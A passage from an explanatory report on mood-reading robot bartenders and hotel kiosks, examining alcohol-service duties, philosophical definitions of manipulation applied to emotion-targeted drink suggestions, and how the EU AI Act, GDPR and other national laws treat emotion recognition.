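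If the effect is real, it makes a mood-reading robot bartender harder to evaluate. Suppose a hotel replaces a human bartender with one and finds that guests drinking alone order sweeter and richer cocktails. A robot that couldn't detect moods might have led to the same orders, though the supplier may credit them to the robot detecting the guests' sadness. No published field experiment appears to have tested whether a robot sells more because it detects moods.

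### Serving alcohol

People who serve alcohol have duties that may conflict with selling it. In England and Wales, the Licensing Act 2003 makes it an offence to knowingly sell alcohol to someone who is drunk, or to sell it to anyone under 18. Many American states have "dram shop" laws, which can make a bar liable for harm caused by a customer it kept serving while they were visibly drunk. Bartenders therefore have to watch for drunkenness and stop serving in time, even if the customer wants more. The rules vary from place to place, so an operator needs to check the local ones.

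An emotion classifier doesn't help with this duty and may work against it. None of Moodie's seven labels means "drunk". A man laughing loudly over his fifth cocktail will probably be labelled happy, and a rule that matches happy customers with festive drinks would offer him a sixth. The diary studies suggest this danger is realistic, because binge drinking was more common on days when people were in a good mood.

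When a robot identifies a customer as sad and recommends a cocktail as a remedy, it makes more or less the suggestion that Britain's advertising code for print and online media forbids. The code does not allow advertisements to imply that alcohol can overcome loneliness or boredom, or that it can change a person's mood, but it may not cover what appears on a kiosk's screen.

An operator who still wants to use mood readings at a bar could let a label of "sad" or "angry" prompt the robot to mention food, water or an alcohol-free cocktail, or to call a member of staff, but never to suggest a stronger drink or a larger measure, or to raise the price. A wrong reading would then do the guest little harm, since she can ignore the suggestion and order what she came for.

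The robot should not refuse to serve a guest alcohol because it has labelled them sad. Being sad is not the same as being drunk, and a guest who has just come from a funeral is entitled to a glass of wine. The decision to stop serving depends on how much a guest has drunk and how they are behaving. The robot can count the drinks it has poured for them but not those they had elsewhere, so a member of staff still has to look at the guest and decide.

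## Telling attentive service from manipulation

A bartender who sees a regular come in with slumped shoulders may pour the usual drink without asking, keep the conversation short and seat a noisy party at the far end of the room. Few people would call this manipulation. Guests come back for it, and a bartender who greeted a mourner the same way as a birthday party would be bad at the job. Defenders of service robots can fairly ask why a machine would be wrong to act on a guest's mood when the same behavior from a person is good service.

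Shlomo Cohen counts many of the small influences that put people at ease, such as calming someone's insecurities, as manipulation. He argues that because social life depends on manipulation, it is not typically bad. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as one of two opposite faults. The other is doing too little to influence people, such as letting a friend drive home drunk without trying to stop them. A robot that never tried to influence anyone would have this second fault. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) describes both views.

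Human warmth can also have commercial motives. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild described in 1983 how Delta Air Lines trained flight attendants to treat the cabin as their own living room and the passengers as guests. Some attendants smiled sincerely and others acted, but the airline wanted them all to smile.

### What changes when a machine does it

Bartenders, like robots, usually infer a customer's mood without saying so, but guests have different expectations of the two. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that people can decide competently without knowing everything that influences them, because they can rely on reasonable assumptions. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet, for example, can guess roughly who put it there and why. Guests likewise know that a bartender can see how they look, but they may not know that a drinks kiosk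 is analysing their faces, and could easily take its camera for a security device. This difference will shrink if mood-reading robots become familiar. It hardly exists for Mixmaster Moodie, whose customers stand in front of the screen to have their mood read.

Memory makes a smaller difference than it first seems, because a robot does not need a guest's history to find her weak points. Susser and colleagues point out that software can compare one person with patterns in a whole population, which may reveal weaknesses that she has not noticed herself. A robot could do this on her first visit. Memory still makes some difference, because regulars like a bartender who remembers them and know who is doing the remembering, while a guest would not expect a robot in Lisbon to know that she looked sad in Seoul.

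A cynical bartender can push doubles on a few lonely guests a night. If 500 robots had a rule to offer doubles to guests they labelled sad, and each labelled ten guests sad in an evening, they would make 5,000 such offers. However, the robots' owner can read and delete that rule in an afternoon, while nobody can change the habits of 500 bartenders that quickly.

Human staff often have sales targets too, but a bartender can still decide that a guest has had enough, while a robot will take the guest's interests into account only if its designer included them. Sad people seem willing to pay more, so software that learns from its own sales could learn to associate a certain expression with accepting more expensive drinks, even without a rule about sadness.

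Finally, the guest can't read the robot in return. Most adults have years of practice at spotting a sales pitch, and she may notice a bartender glance at the manager or smile a little too quickly. A robot can look equally friendly whether it suggests tap water or the most expensive malt whisky.

The sales target seems the most important of these differences. Without one, a robot could still invade a guest's privacy or misjudge her, but there would be little reason to use her mood against her. The legal scholar Ryan Calo similarly sees a warning sign in digital marketing when the seller's interests diverge from the customer's. Susser and colleagues disagree, arguing that hidden influence wrongs people even when it benefits them.

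### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser and colleagues contrast manipulation with persuasion and coercion. Someone who persuades you offers reasons or incentives you can weigh, and someone who coerces you leaves you no acceptable alternative. In both cases you know what is happening. A manipulator influences your decision without your knowledge, usually by exploiting a weakness in how you decide.

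Their examples involve drink. You love martinis but ought not to have one, and your friends parade the finest martinis in front of you. They have not manipulated you, because you can see the temptation and struggle with it. Other friends, who know that you worry about your weight, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. These friends have manipulated you, even though you stay sober and agree that this is best.

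Because it is hard to prove that a manipulator changed a particular person's decision, Susser and colleagues concentrate on "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. These practices hide the influence, exploit a vulnerability and target the individual, although strictly only the hiding is necessary. Closer targeting makes a practice more worrying.

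The most common objection is that people often manipulate each other openly. Victims of guilt trips or constant nagging generally know what the other person wants. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, discusses a case by the philosopher Moti Gorin in which two colleagues compete for a promotion and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival makes no secret of his intentions as he drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and praises drunkenness until she relapses. Susser and colleagues reply that someone tempted openly either cannot resist, which is coercion, or can resist and gives in for bad reasons. Neither description fits the relapse very well. An openly pushy robot in a bar could do much the same to a guest who is trying not to drink.

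Klenk also objects using the example of a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what the buyer's colleagues would think if they saw him in that car. If the buyer sees through the tactic, the influence is no longer hidden, so by this definition it is no longer manipulation, although the salesman has done nothing differently. The definition could then lead people to partly blame customers who fail to notice, and lead governments to educate buyers rather than restrain sellers. Susser and colleagues can answer most of this by judging the salesman's practice, whether or not it works. That answer doesn't help with the relapse, because the rival hides nothing.

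### Manipulation as indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they try to get you to do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method shows you any reasons you have for doing so. The test is whether they would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons to you. *Rethinking Manipulation*, a later piece by Klenk, drops the word "carelessness" because it suggests laziness, when many manipulators are clever and plan thoroughly.

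This covers Gorin's case, since the rival doesn't care whether his colleague has any good reason to drink. It would also cover a notification in a meditation app whose designers only wanted to increase engagement. BRILLO's designers also aim to increase engagement.

The obvious objection is that the definition covers too much. Many sellers are not trying to reveal a buyer's reasons, so much ordinary trade would count as manipulative. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not always wrong, for example when parents steer young children. The reply is consistent, but it makes the word less useful to a hotelier, who would still have to ask whether a manipulative robot is a problem.

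Klenk also doubts that most AI machines can aim to reveal reasons, because they do not grasp what a reason is. Taken literally, this view would make a robot's warning about a wet floor manipulative. It makes more sense to apply the test to the people who chose the robot's rules and ask why they chose them.

### Trickery, pressure and lack of reflection

Robert Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal, for example by giving them a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. This fits Iago's treatment of Othello well, but it doesn't fit nagging, which can be manipulative without tricking anyone.

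Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King count some pressure short of coercion as manipulation. Their example is a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. A robot that repeated an offer while a queue formed behind the guest would come close to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers who discuss pressure think it accounts for only some manipulation. Noggle has since tried to unite pressure with trickery by defining manipulation as influence that works through a mistake, which may be a faulty belief or a choice against one's better judgement. Critics may doubt that everyone who gives in to nagging is making a mistake, since agreeing can be a sensible way to end it.

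Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" is itself a value judgement, so the definition assumes an answer to the question it should settle. Klenk objects that many harmless influences do not aim at reflection. Soft lighting in a bar is an example. Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation, and has proposed a legal right against it based on an approximate definition.

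### One guest and four robots

In this example, a woman is sitting alone at a hotel bar at ten in the evening, and the robot's software has labelled her sad. The hotel programmed the two whisky suggestions below because guests with that label buy more expensive drinks. It programmed the question and the offer of a quiet table to make guests comfortable. The philosophers wrote their definitions for other cases, so the verdicts extend their work.

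| What the robot does | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Pressure (Faden and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a double whisky | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative if the hotel thinks she has no good reason to want it | Not after one suggestion |
| Suggests the same whisky and says why | Not manipulative if it gives the real reason | Probably still manipulative | Depends on whether the stated reason is sound | Possibly, if other people can hear |
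| Asks how her evening is going | Not manipulative unless it uses her answer covertly | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Offers a quiet table and water | Borderline | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |

The plain whisky suggestion is manipulative on most of these accounts. The guest sees an ordinary recommendation and doesn't know that the robot chose it because of a weakness it had detected. The suggestion is probably manipulative under Sunstein's definition too, because nothing in it prompts her to think about why she is getting it.

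Whether the second version is manipulative depends largely on how honest its explanation is. "You look sad, and a whisky might cheer you up" gives the guest a reason to drink but leaves out the hotel's reason for offering. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the public learns that warnings on cigarette packets exist because the alcohol industry paid officials to drive smokers towards drink. The warnings would still be true, but people would rightly feel manipulated. To meet their standard, the robot would have to say something like "our software thinks you look sad, and guests who look sad spend more". Few hotels would approve that script, but a guest who heard it would have the information she needed to refuse, so Susser and colleagues should be satisfied. Klenk might still object, because the hotel would presumably have used any other line that sold as much whisky.

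No account of manipulation objects to a robot asking a guest about her evening if it uses the answer only to find out what she would like. If it asks in order to find the best moment to mention the whisky, that is no better than suggesting the whisky without asking, and perhaps worse, because she would have supplied the information herself.

The quiet table is the hardest case for Susser and colleagues. The robot doesn't tell the guest that it offered the table because she looked sad, and good intentions don't settle the matter, since the friends who posted articles about calories also meant well. But those friends used their friend's worry about her weight to change her mind, while the robot adds an option that the guest can judge for herself. Susser and colleagues say that nudges are manipulative if they are hidden and exploit vulnerabilities, and on that wording the offer is acceptable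 because it exploits nothing. A good waiter would do the same. If the hotel had found that guests at quiet tables stay longer and order more, the same offer would look rather different under Klenk's test.

### If she is not sad

Suppose a robot suggests whisky to a woman because its classifier labels her sad, but she is only tired. Susser and colleagues compare manipulating to deceiving, which requires that the other person end up with a false belief, unlike lying, which doesn't require that anyone believe the lie. So the suggestion may fail to manipulate her, but the practice of targeting sad guests is still manipulative. Klenk reaches the same conclusion more directly, because his test concerns the influencer's aims and not the guest's state. A hotel therefore can't defend the practice by pointing out that its classifier is usually wrong.

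Under the trickery account, a wrong reading matters more when the robot tells the guest what mood it detected. Telling a contented woman that she looks sad could give her a false belief about how she seems to others, or make her doubt her own judgement. Noggle judges influence by what the influencer thinks, so he would excuse an honest mistake. Other philosophers consider whether the belief is actually faulty, and could condemn the same mistake. The excuse is weaker for a hotel that knows most of its "sad" labels are wrong and lets the robot state them as fact.

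Harm and manipulation do not always occur together. If the robot labels a grieving guest happy and suggests a double to celebrate, nobody has targeted her grief, but the suggestion may still do her more harm than offering a whisky to a woman who is merely tired.

Whether a practice counts as manipulation can also depend on how the software's rule came about. Susser and colleagues require that somebody intends the influence to be hidden. If software learns from sales data to offer more expensive drinks to people with downturned mouths, nobody intends this at first. Once the supplier sees the pattern and leaves it in place, it is much harder to call the influence accidental. Under Klenk's test, the practice would count as manipulation from the start if the company had told the software to raise sales and never considered whether its suggestions gave guests a reason to buy.

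### Emotion in advertising

The best-known case involves moods inferred from online activity. Susser and colleagues describe a May 2017 report in an Australian newspaper about a leaked Facebook strategy document. According to the report, Facebook could tell in real time from posts, pictures and activity when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" or "useless", and advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 at such moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target advertisements. Susser and colleagues consider the described practice manipulative "beyond any doubt" and leave open only whether Facebook engaged in it. The document is good evidence that Facebook had considered the commercial value of inferred moods, but weak evidence that it sold access to them.

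In 2012 Facebook altered what more than 689,000 users saw, without their knowledge, to find out whether this affected their emotional states. A hotel could run a similar experiment on a much smaller scale with a robot that reads guests' moods and chooses the music.

Companies have also tried reading faces in public places. In 2015 the advertising agency M&C Saatchi tested a poster in London with a camera that gauged whether passers-by looked happy, sad or neutral, and the software used their reactions to develop new versions of the advertisement. In 2018 the operator of a metro line in São Paulo put cameras on platform doors to estimate the emotion, age and gender of passengers looking at advertisements, until a court ordered it to stop. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained documents describing trials at British railway stations in which Amazon's software also estimated people's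 emotion, age and gender. The documents suggested that the results could be used for advertising. The company working on those trials said that it had discontinued the emotion analysis.

These systems mostly measured how people in general responded to an advertisement, which is much less intrusive than choosing an offer for one person because she looks sad.

### Emotion in pricing

Surveillance pricing means using data about individual customers to set different prices for the same product. In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered several companies to hand over documents about the practice. Its staff published early findings in research summaries while the study continued (FTC, 2025). According to the FTC, firms that sell pricing tools can use data such as a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements. An FTC staff post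 adds that these firms have access to inferred data, and that techniques for targeting advertisements could be used to target prices.

A mood label is a kind of inferred data, so a seller could in principle feed one into such a tool, but this isn't evidence that anyone does. The law firm BCLP notes in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that the staff's summaries discuss only hypothetical uses. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) accused the commission's outgoing Democratic majority of rushing out the summaries to get a press release before President Trump took office.

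State legislators have moved faster. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted over 100 bills on data-driven pricing in 2026 alone in *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026). New York passed a disclosure law in 2025, and Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey enacted broader laws in 2026. Maryland's law, in force since 1 October, stops certain food retailers and delivery services from using personal data to charge a particular customer more, according to Venable's *Maryland Leads Wave of State Surveillance Pricing Regulation* (2026). New Jersey's law comes closest to covering mood-reading, because it applies to data that shops collect through cameras, sensors and biometric monitoring, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026).

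Both of those laws mainly cover food shopping and probably don't apply to a cocktail robot in a hotel. New York's proposed One Fair Price Act might, since it would apply to nearly all businesses. Penalties would be up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones, or the profits if those are greater. The legislature has passed it, and the governor has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup*. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that New York's city council has approved its own ban.

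A ban on personalised prices would not necessarily stop a robot from recommending a double whisky only to guests who look sad. The hotel could charge everyone the same price for the drink and still take more money from those guests.

### Hotels and bars

There is no well-documented case of a hotel or bar charging guests according to an inferred emotion. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a guest shown one price on a screen couldn't tell that the next guest would see another, and a hotel would have little reason to advertise the practice. Hotels have long changed room rates with demand, but that requires no information about how guests feel.

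Using inferred emotion to choose what to offer is more common, and so far fairly open. Moodie and the cocktail robot at Gimpo airport match drinks to facial expressions as an advertised attraction, so customers know their expressions are being read, although Doosan has not explained why a given emotion leads to a given cocktail. Richtech's Scorpion is harder to judge because its sales page doesn't explain how a customer's mood affects the suggestions. A bar owner could ask Richtech how each mood label changes the order of the suggestions. Moving more expensive drinks up the list for customers labelled "sad" would be manipulation.

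## What the law forbids and requires

Legislators have not written rules for robots that read guests' moods, so a hotel has to work out which general laws apply. The European Union's AI Act depends mostly on whether software infers an emotion from a person's body or voice. Data protection law depends on whether information relates to an identifiable person, and most American biometric laws on whether the data itself could identify someone. A hotel whose kiosk labels a stranger "sad" and deletes the picture a second later would therefore have several legal duties in Lisbon but perhaps hardly any in Las Vegas.

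### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

Under the AI Act, an emotion recognition system is an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Recital 18, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, gives examples such as happiness, anger, embarrassment and amusement. It excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue. It also excludes simply detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless the software uses it to infer an emotion.

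Biometric data here means personal data that software derives from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, including the face, voice, gait and way of typing. Unlike the definition in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, this one does not require that the data can identify somebody (European Commission, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, 2025).

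A robot that records a guest as "happy" meets the EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition, but one that records only "smiling" does not. Renaming the "happy" label "smile" does not take the robot outside the definition if it still treats the smile as proof that the guest is pleased. The European Commission also rejects calling anger an "angry attitude" to avoid the rules. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

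The Act divides duties between the provider, usually the robot's maker, and the deployer, the hotel or bar that uses it. A maker based outside the EU has the same duties as one based there if it sells its robot in the EU.

### What the AI Act bans

Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. A hotel therefore may not use such a system to judge from camera footage whether its receptionists are cheerful. The ban also protects trainees, volunteers and job applicants. Counting how often a receptionist smiles is not emotion recognition unless the system also infers how she feels, for example that she is unhappy with customers because she isn't smiling. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small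 business, the lower amount applies.

Because a bar is also a workplace and the ban refers to "a natural person" rather than an employee, it might, read literally, protect guests too. The European Commission, however, considers software that reads customers' emotions to be outside the ban, because the ban's purpose is to address the imbalance of power between employers and workers. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* takes the same view of shop customers.

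Two other bans could apply to a robot that steers guests, one on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and one on exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The rule from the previous section, which offered a double whisky to guests labelled sad, would probably fall outside both prohibitions. Sadness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, and one expensive drink is hardly significant harm. That could change if the hotel kept pressing drinks on a guest with an alcohol problem, especially if a court counted her dependence as a disability. The hotel is probably more at risk under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, because a practice can be unfair without causing significant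 harm if it leads consumers to buy something they otherwise wouldn't.

### Which duties already apply

In July 2026 the EU moved the start date of its requirements for high-risk AI systems through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the requirements were due to start.

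| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on emotion inference at work, manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, in force |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is operating | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, in force |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The omnibus also added bans that started to apply on 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. The high-risk rules were delayed partly because the technical standards that makers could follow to show compliance were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing.

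Emotion recognition counts as high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists it. From December 2027 a maker will have to manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy, build in logs and human oversight, and register it in an EU database. The hotel will have to follow the maker's instructions, put a competent person in charge and keep the logs for at least six months.

Under the Act's article on *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives makers a reason to launch before that date, and perhaps to put off major improvements to a bad classifier after it.

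The hotel or bar must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than their first exposure. This applies whether the software analyses people live or from a recording, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The notice can be a sign, an icon or a spoken message, but it must be clear and accessible to people with disabilities. One of the Commission's examples is a message before a computer game starts, telling players that the software records their faces and captures their emotions.

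The AI Act doesn't require the notice to give the reason for the mood-reading, but the GDPR requires businesses to tell people the reason. Giving notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful use lawful. A business that fails to give the notice required by the AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### Five robots under the Act

This table applies the Act to five designs a hotel might consider. The high-risk column relies partly on the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The Commission published the draft in May and had apparently not finalised it by early December.

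| Design | Emotion recognition? | Notice to guests now | High-risk rules from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocktail robot that reads faces | Yes | Required | Yes |
| Tiredness detector | No | Probably required | Probably not |
| Sentiment analysis of typed or transcribed words | No | Not for the mood-reading | No |
| Reader of moods from the voice | Yes | Required | Yes |
| Guest-facing camera that also films staff | Yes | Required, for staff too | Yes, and it may breach the workplace ban |

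A cocktail robot that infers customers' moods stays on the high-risk list even if it is meant for fun and customers use it willingly. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* classify as high-risk a system that measures video game players' frustration and amusement, and a watch that tells only its wearer what mood they are in. A maker can exempt a listed system if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics, and choosing a drink based on someone's inferred mood seems to involve this.

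If Doosan sold Moodie in the EU, the kiosk would be on the same list as a police camera that flags aggressive posture. That seems strict for a machine that matches drinks to facial expressions. The best defence of the rule is that a harmless kiosk and a predatory one make the same inference, and an operator could turn the first into the second by changing which drink goes with "sad".

Recital 18 of the EU AI Act excludes fatigue from the definition of emotion recognition. Its example is a system that prevents accidents among pilots and drivers, but the wording isn't limited to safety. A machine like the Robo-Barista that detects only tiredness, and offers an extra shot, is therefore not an emotion recognition system. It would become one if it also classified customers as "bored" or "stressed".

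The bar should probably still put up a notice, because the same duty to inform people covers biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories by their biometric data, and "tired" looks like a category. Biometric categorisation is high-risk if it infers sensitive characteristics such as health. The Commission's draft treats a driver's drowsiness alarm as not high-risk, so a coffee robot probably isn't either, but a robot that claimed to detect exhaustion as a medical condition might be.

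The European Commission says that inferring a mood from written text is not emotion recognition under the Act, because the text is not biometric data. How a person types is biometric, so software that inferred annoyance from hard, fast keystrokes would count as emotion recognition.

Transcribed speech should count as text if the software analyses only the transcript. This is less clear when a general model receives the recording itself, since a supplier would struggle to prove that the model did not use the tone of voice. The draft high-risk guidelines also treat AI components that work together as one system, so BRILLO, which combines words with the face and voice, could not avoid the rules on the grounds that one component analyses text. A robot that talks must also make clear that the guest is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

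In the Sanbot experiment, words matched people's own reports better than faces did, so analysing words may be the more accurate option as well as the one with the fewest duties under the Act. This is a strong reason for a designer to start with words.

Yunji's telephone system, which reportedly detects when a guest's tone turns to complaint, would be high-risk in a European hotel. The Commission's draft gives a very similar example, a call centre that analyses customers' tone, pitch and volume to decide when to transfer them to a human agent. Such a system is high-risk whether or not it identifies the caller. Software that reports only that a guest is speaking loudly is outside the definition of emotion recognition until the hotel uses the loudness to infer anger.

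A camera aimed at guests may also film a bartender hundreds of times a shift. The European Commission accepts that systems aimed at other people, such as cameras that look for aggression in a football crowd, will sometimes infer the emotions of staff. It considers these systems outside the workplace ban if the deployer takes steps to avoid screening employees and makes sure that they suffer no harm from it. In its stricter supermarket example, the shop has ensured that no employees are tracked. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* similarly interprets the rules as allowing call centres to track customers' emotions only if they do not track employees' emotions at the same time.

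A bar can't rely on the football example with much confidence, because nobody's safety depends on a cocktail recommendation. It is safer to point the camera away from the work area and discard any face outside a marked spot before the classifier runs. If a manager asked the supplier for the bartenders' mood scores, the bar would be breaking the law.

### Anonymous moods and the GDPR

The GDPR applies to a mood reading if somebody could reasonably link it to a particular guest, even if the robot doesn't have the guest's name. A hotel could often make that link through a room key, a card payment or ordinary security footage. The hotel then needs a lawful reason to process the data and must tell guests what it does with them, even if it deletes the picture within a second.

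Special-category data includes data about health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify a person uniquely. Much stricter rules apply to it, and hotels will usually need the guest's explicit consent, which the next section discusses. Emotion isn't on the list, so a single label of "sad" for an unrecognised guest is normally ordinary personal data. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national regulators, gave a similar example in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. A shop that estimates customers' age and gender to choose advertisements, without creating templates to recognise them, is not processing special-category data.

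A hotel can still fall into the stricter category if its robot recognises a regular guest's face to compare today's expression with last week's, because the robot is then using biometric data to identify her. This design would help most with guests whose faces naturally look sad, but the stricter rules would apply to it.

Mood data is also likely to count as sensitive when it reveals something about a guest's health. A label of "depressed" is probably health data, and a transcript of what a guest says may mention chemotherapy. In August 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that publishing a spouse's name can count as processing sensitive data, because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. In October 2024 it ruled that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. On that reasoning, a year of "sad" labels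 attached to one loyalty account might be health data, though no court appears to have decided this.

The European Data Protection Board opposes using facial recognition to infer emotions in public spaces, according to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*. That policy position doesn't by itself make an emotion-reading kiosk illegal.

### The United Kingdom

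The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its data protection law has much the same definitions as the GDPR. In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warned organisations about emotion analysis technologies, which its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said "may not work yet, or indeed ever". The regulator added that it had yet to see an emotion AI product that satisfied data protection law. In its June 2025 strategy for AI and biometrics, it promised to set a high bar for systems that infer emotions.

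None of this bans a robot bartender in London from reading customers' moods. But the regulator's doubts about accuracy matter legally, because the law requires data processing to be fair and no more than necessary. A hotel would struggle to explain why it needs a mood label that is often wrong when it could ask guests what they want.

### Illinois, New York City and Portland

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is a particular legal risk for companies because individuals can sue under it. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. A company must tell people in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and get a signed release. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since August 2024, a person can recover only once for repeated collection of the same data by the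 same method, and an electronic signature is enough for the release.

Affectiva's software locates the eyes, nose and chin, which sounds like a scan of face geometry. It is unsettled whether such a scan is covered by the law if nobody could use it to identify the person. In *Zellmer v. Meta*, a case about the numerical "face signatures" Facebook computed from photographs, a federal appeals court in California held in June 2024 that it is not. That ruling doesn't bind Illinois state courts. A Chicago hotel whose robot recognises returning guests by face should assume that the law applies.

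New York City's rule is easier to follow. Since July 2021, food and drink establishments (including bars), shops and places of entertainment that collect customers' biometric identifier information have had to post a clear sign at every customer entrance. They may not sell that information or otherwise profit from sharing it. A customer can sue for $500 over a missing sign if the business doesn't post one within 30 days of a written complaint, and for up to $5,000 over an intentional or reckless sale.

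A business must post the sign only if it uses the characteristic to identify someone or help identify them, so a kiosk that reads moods without storing faces probably doesn't need one. The law doesn't name hotels, but it covers their bars and restaurants as food and drink establishments.

Since January 2021, Portland, Oregon, has banned private companies from using face recognition technologies in places of public accommodation, which include hotels and bars. Its definition of these technologies includes "characterizing facial features", which sounds like reading expressions, but it refers to processes that use face recognition, which the city defines as searching for a match in a collection of images. A mood classifier makes no such search, so an operator could reasonably argue that the ban doesn't apply. However, the definition is ambiguous, and the operator would risk damages of at least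 $1,000 for each day of violation.

### China, South Korea and Japan

In China, the Personal Information Protection Law allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where necessary for public security, with prominent signs. Using the images for another purpose requires each person's separate consent. Measures that took effect on 1 June 2025 ban face recognition equipment inside hotel rooms, public bathrooms, changing rooms and toilets. They concern technology that identifies people, so they don't directly cover a classifier that outputs only moods, but the Personal Information Protection Law does if the images relate to identifiable guests.

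Another Chinese proposal would require some AI providers to assess users' emotions. The country's internet regulator published the draft rules in December 2025, and they cover AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Providers would also have to assess users' dependence on the service and intervene in extreme cases. A hotel robot that chats with guests could conceivably fall under these rules. The draft treats some form of emotional assessment as a safety measure, whereas the EU treats emotion recognition from faces and voices as a risk to control.

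South Korea is unusual in having a rule suited to robots. Since September 2023, its Personal Information Protection Act has covered cameras on moving machines, such as delivery robots and drones. A business may use them to film people in public places if it makes the filming clear, for example with a light or sign, and the people don't object. Fixed cameras in public places are lawful only for listed purposes, such as preventing crime or fire. Recommending drinks is not a listed purpose, so a kiosk that films only customers who press a button is probably legally safer than one that films everyone who passes.

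South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses to tell users in advance about generative AI and "high-impact" AI. The listed high-impact areas include medical care, hiring and lending, but not reading customers' moods. A business would still have to give notice if its robot used a language model to generate conversation.

Japan's rules are the lightest of the three. Its data protection law requires a business to specify and announce why it collects personal information. The regulator's guidance applies this rule even to shops that estimate customers' age and sex from camera images and delete the images immediately. A guest's mood isn't among the kinds of information, such as medical history, that a business needs consent to collect. The AI law that Japan passed in 2025 has no fines.

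### What regulators and courts have decided

The closest precedent for a hotel is a Hungarian case, in which the data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €700,000 at the time) on 8 February 2022. The bank's software analysed recordings of customer service calls for keywords and signs of emotion, then ranked the callers by dissatisfaction so that staff could decide whom to call back. The bank said it wanted to check quality and prevent complaints. Its notices did not tell customers that software was analysing their emotions, and customers had no real way to object. The bank's own assessment had identified the processing as high-risk.

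The authority rejected the bank's claim that its business interests justified the analysis, and said that only freely given, informed consent could justify it. It decided this under the GDPR, more than two years before the AI Act existed. A hotel that uses a caller's tone to catch complaints early would be doing nearly the same thing, and its good intentions would not be a better defence.

Idec, a consumer organisation, sued ViaQuatro, the private operator of a São Paulo metro line, over cameras on platform doors that read passengers' faces. A court ordered the cameras off in September 2018, five months after the company installed them. In May 2021 a judge found that the company had collected the data without passengers' consent and ordered it to pay 100,000 reais in damages, which an appeal court raised to 500,000 reais in 2023. The operator had argued that the system identified nobody.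 The case is more relevant to a hotel that puts such cameras by its lifts than to a bar with a cocktail kiosk, because passengers who need a train have less choice than people who approach a kiosk.

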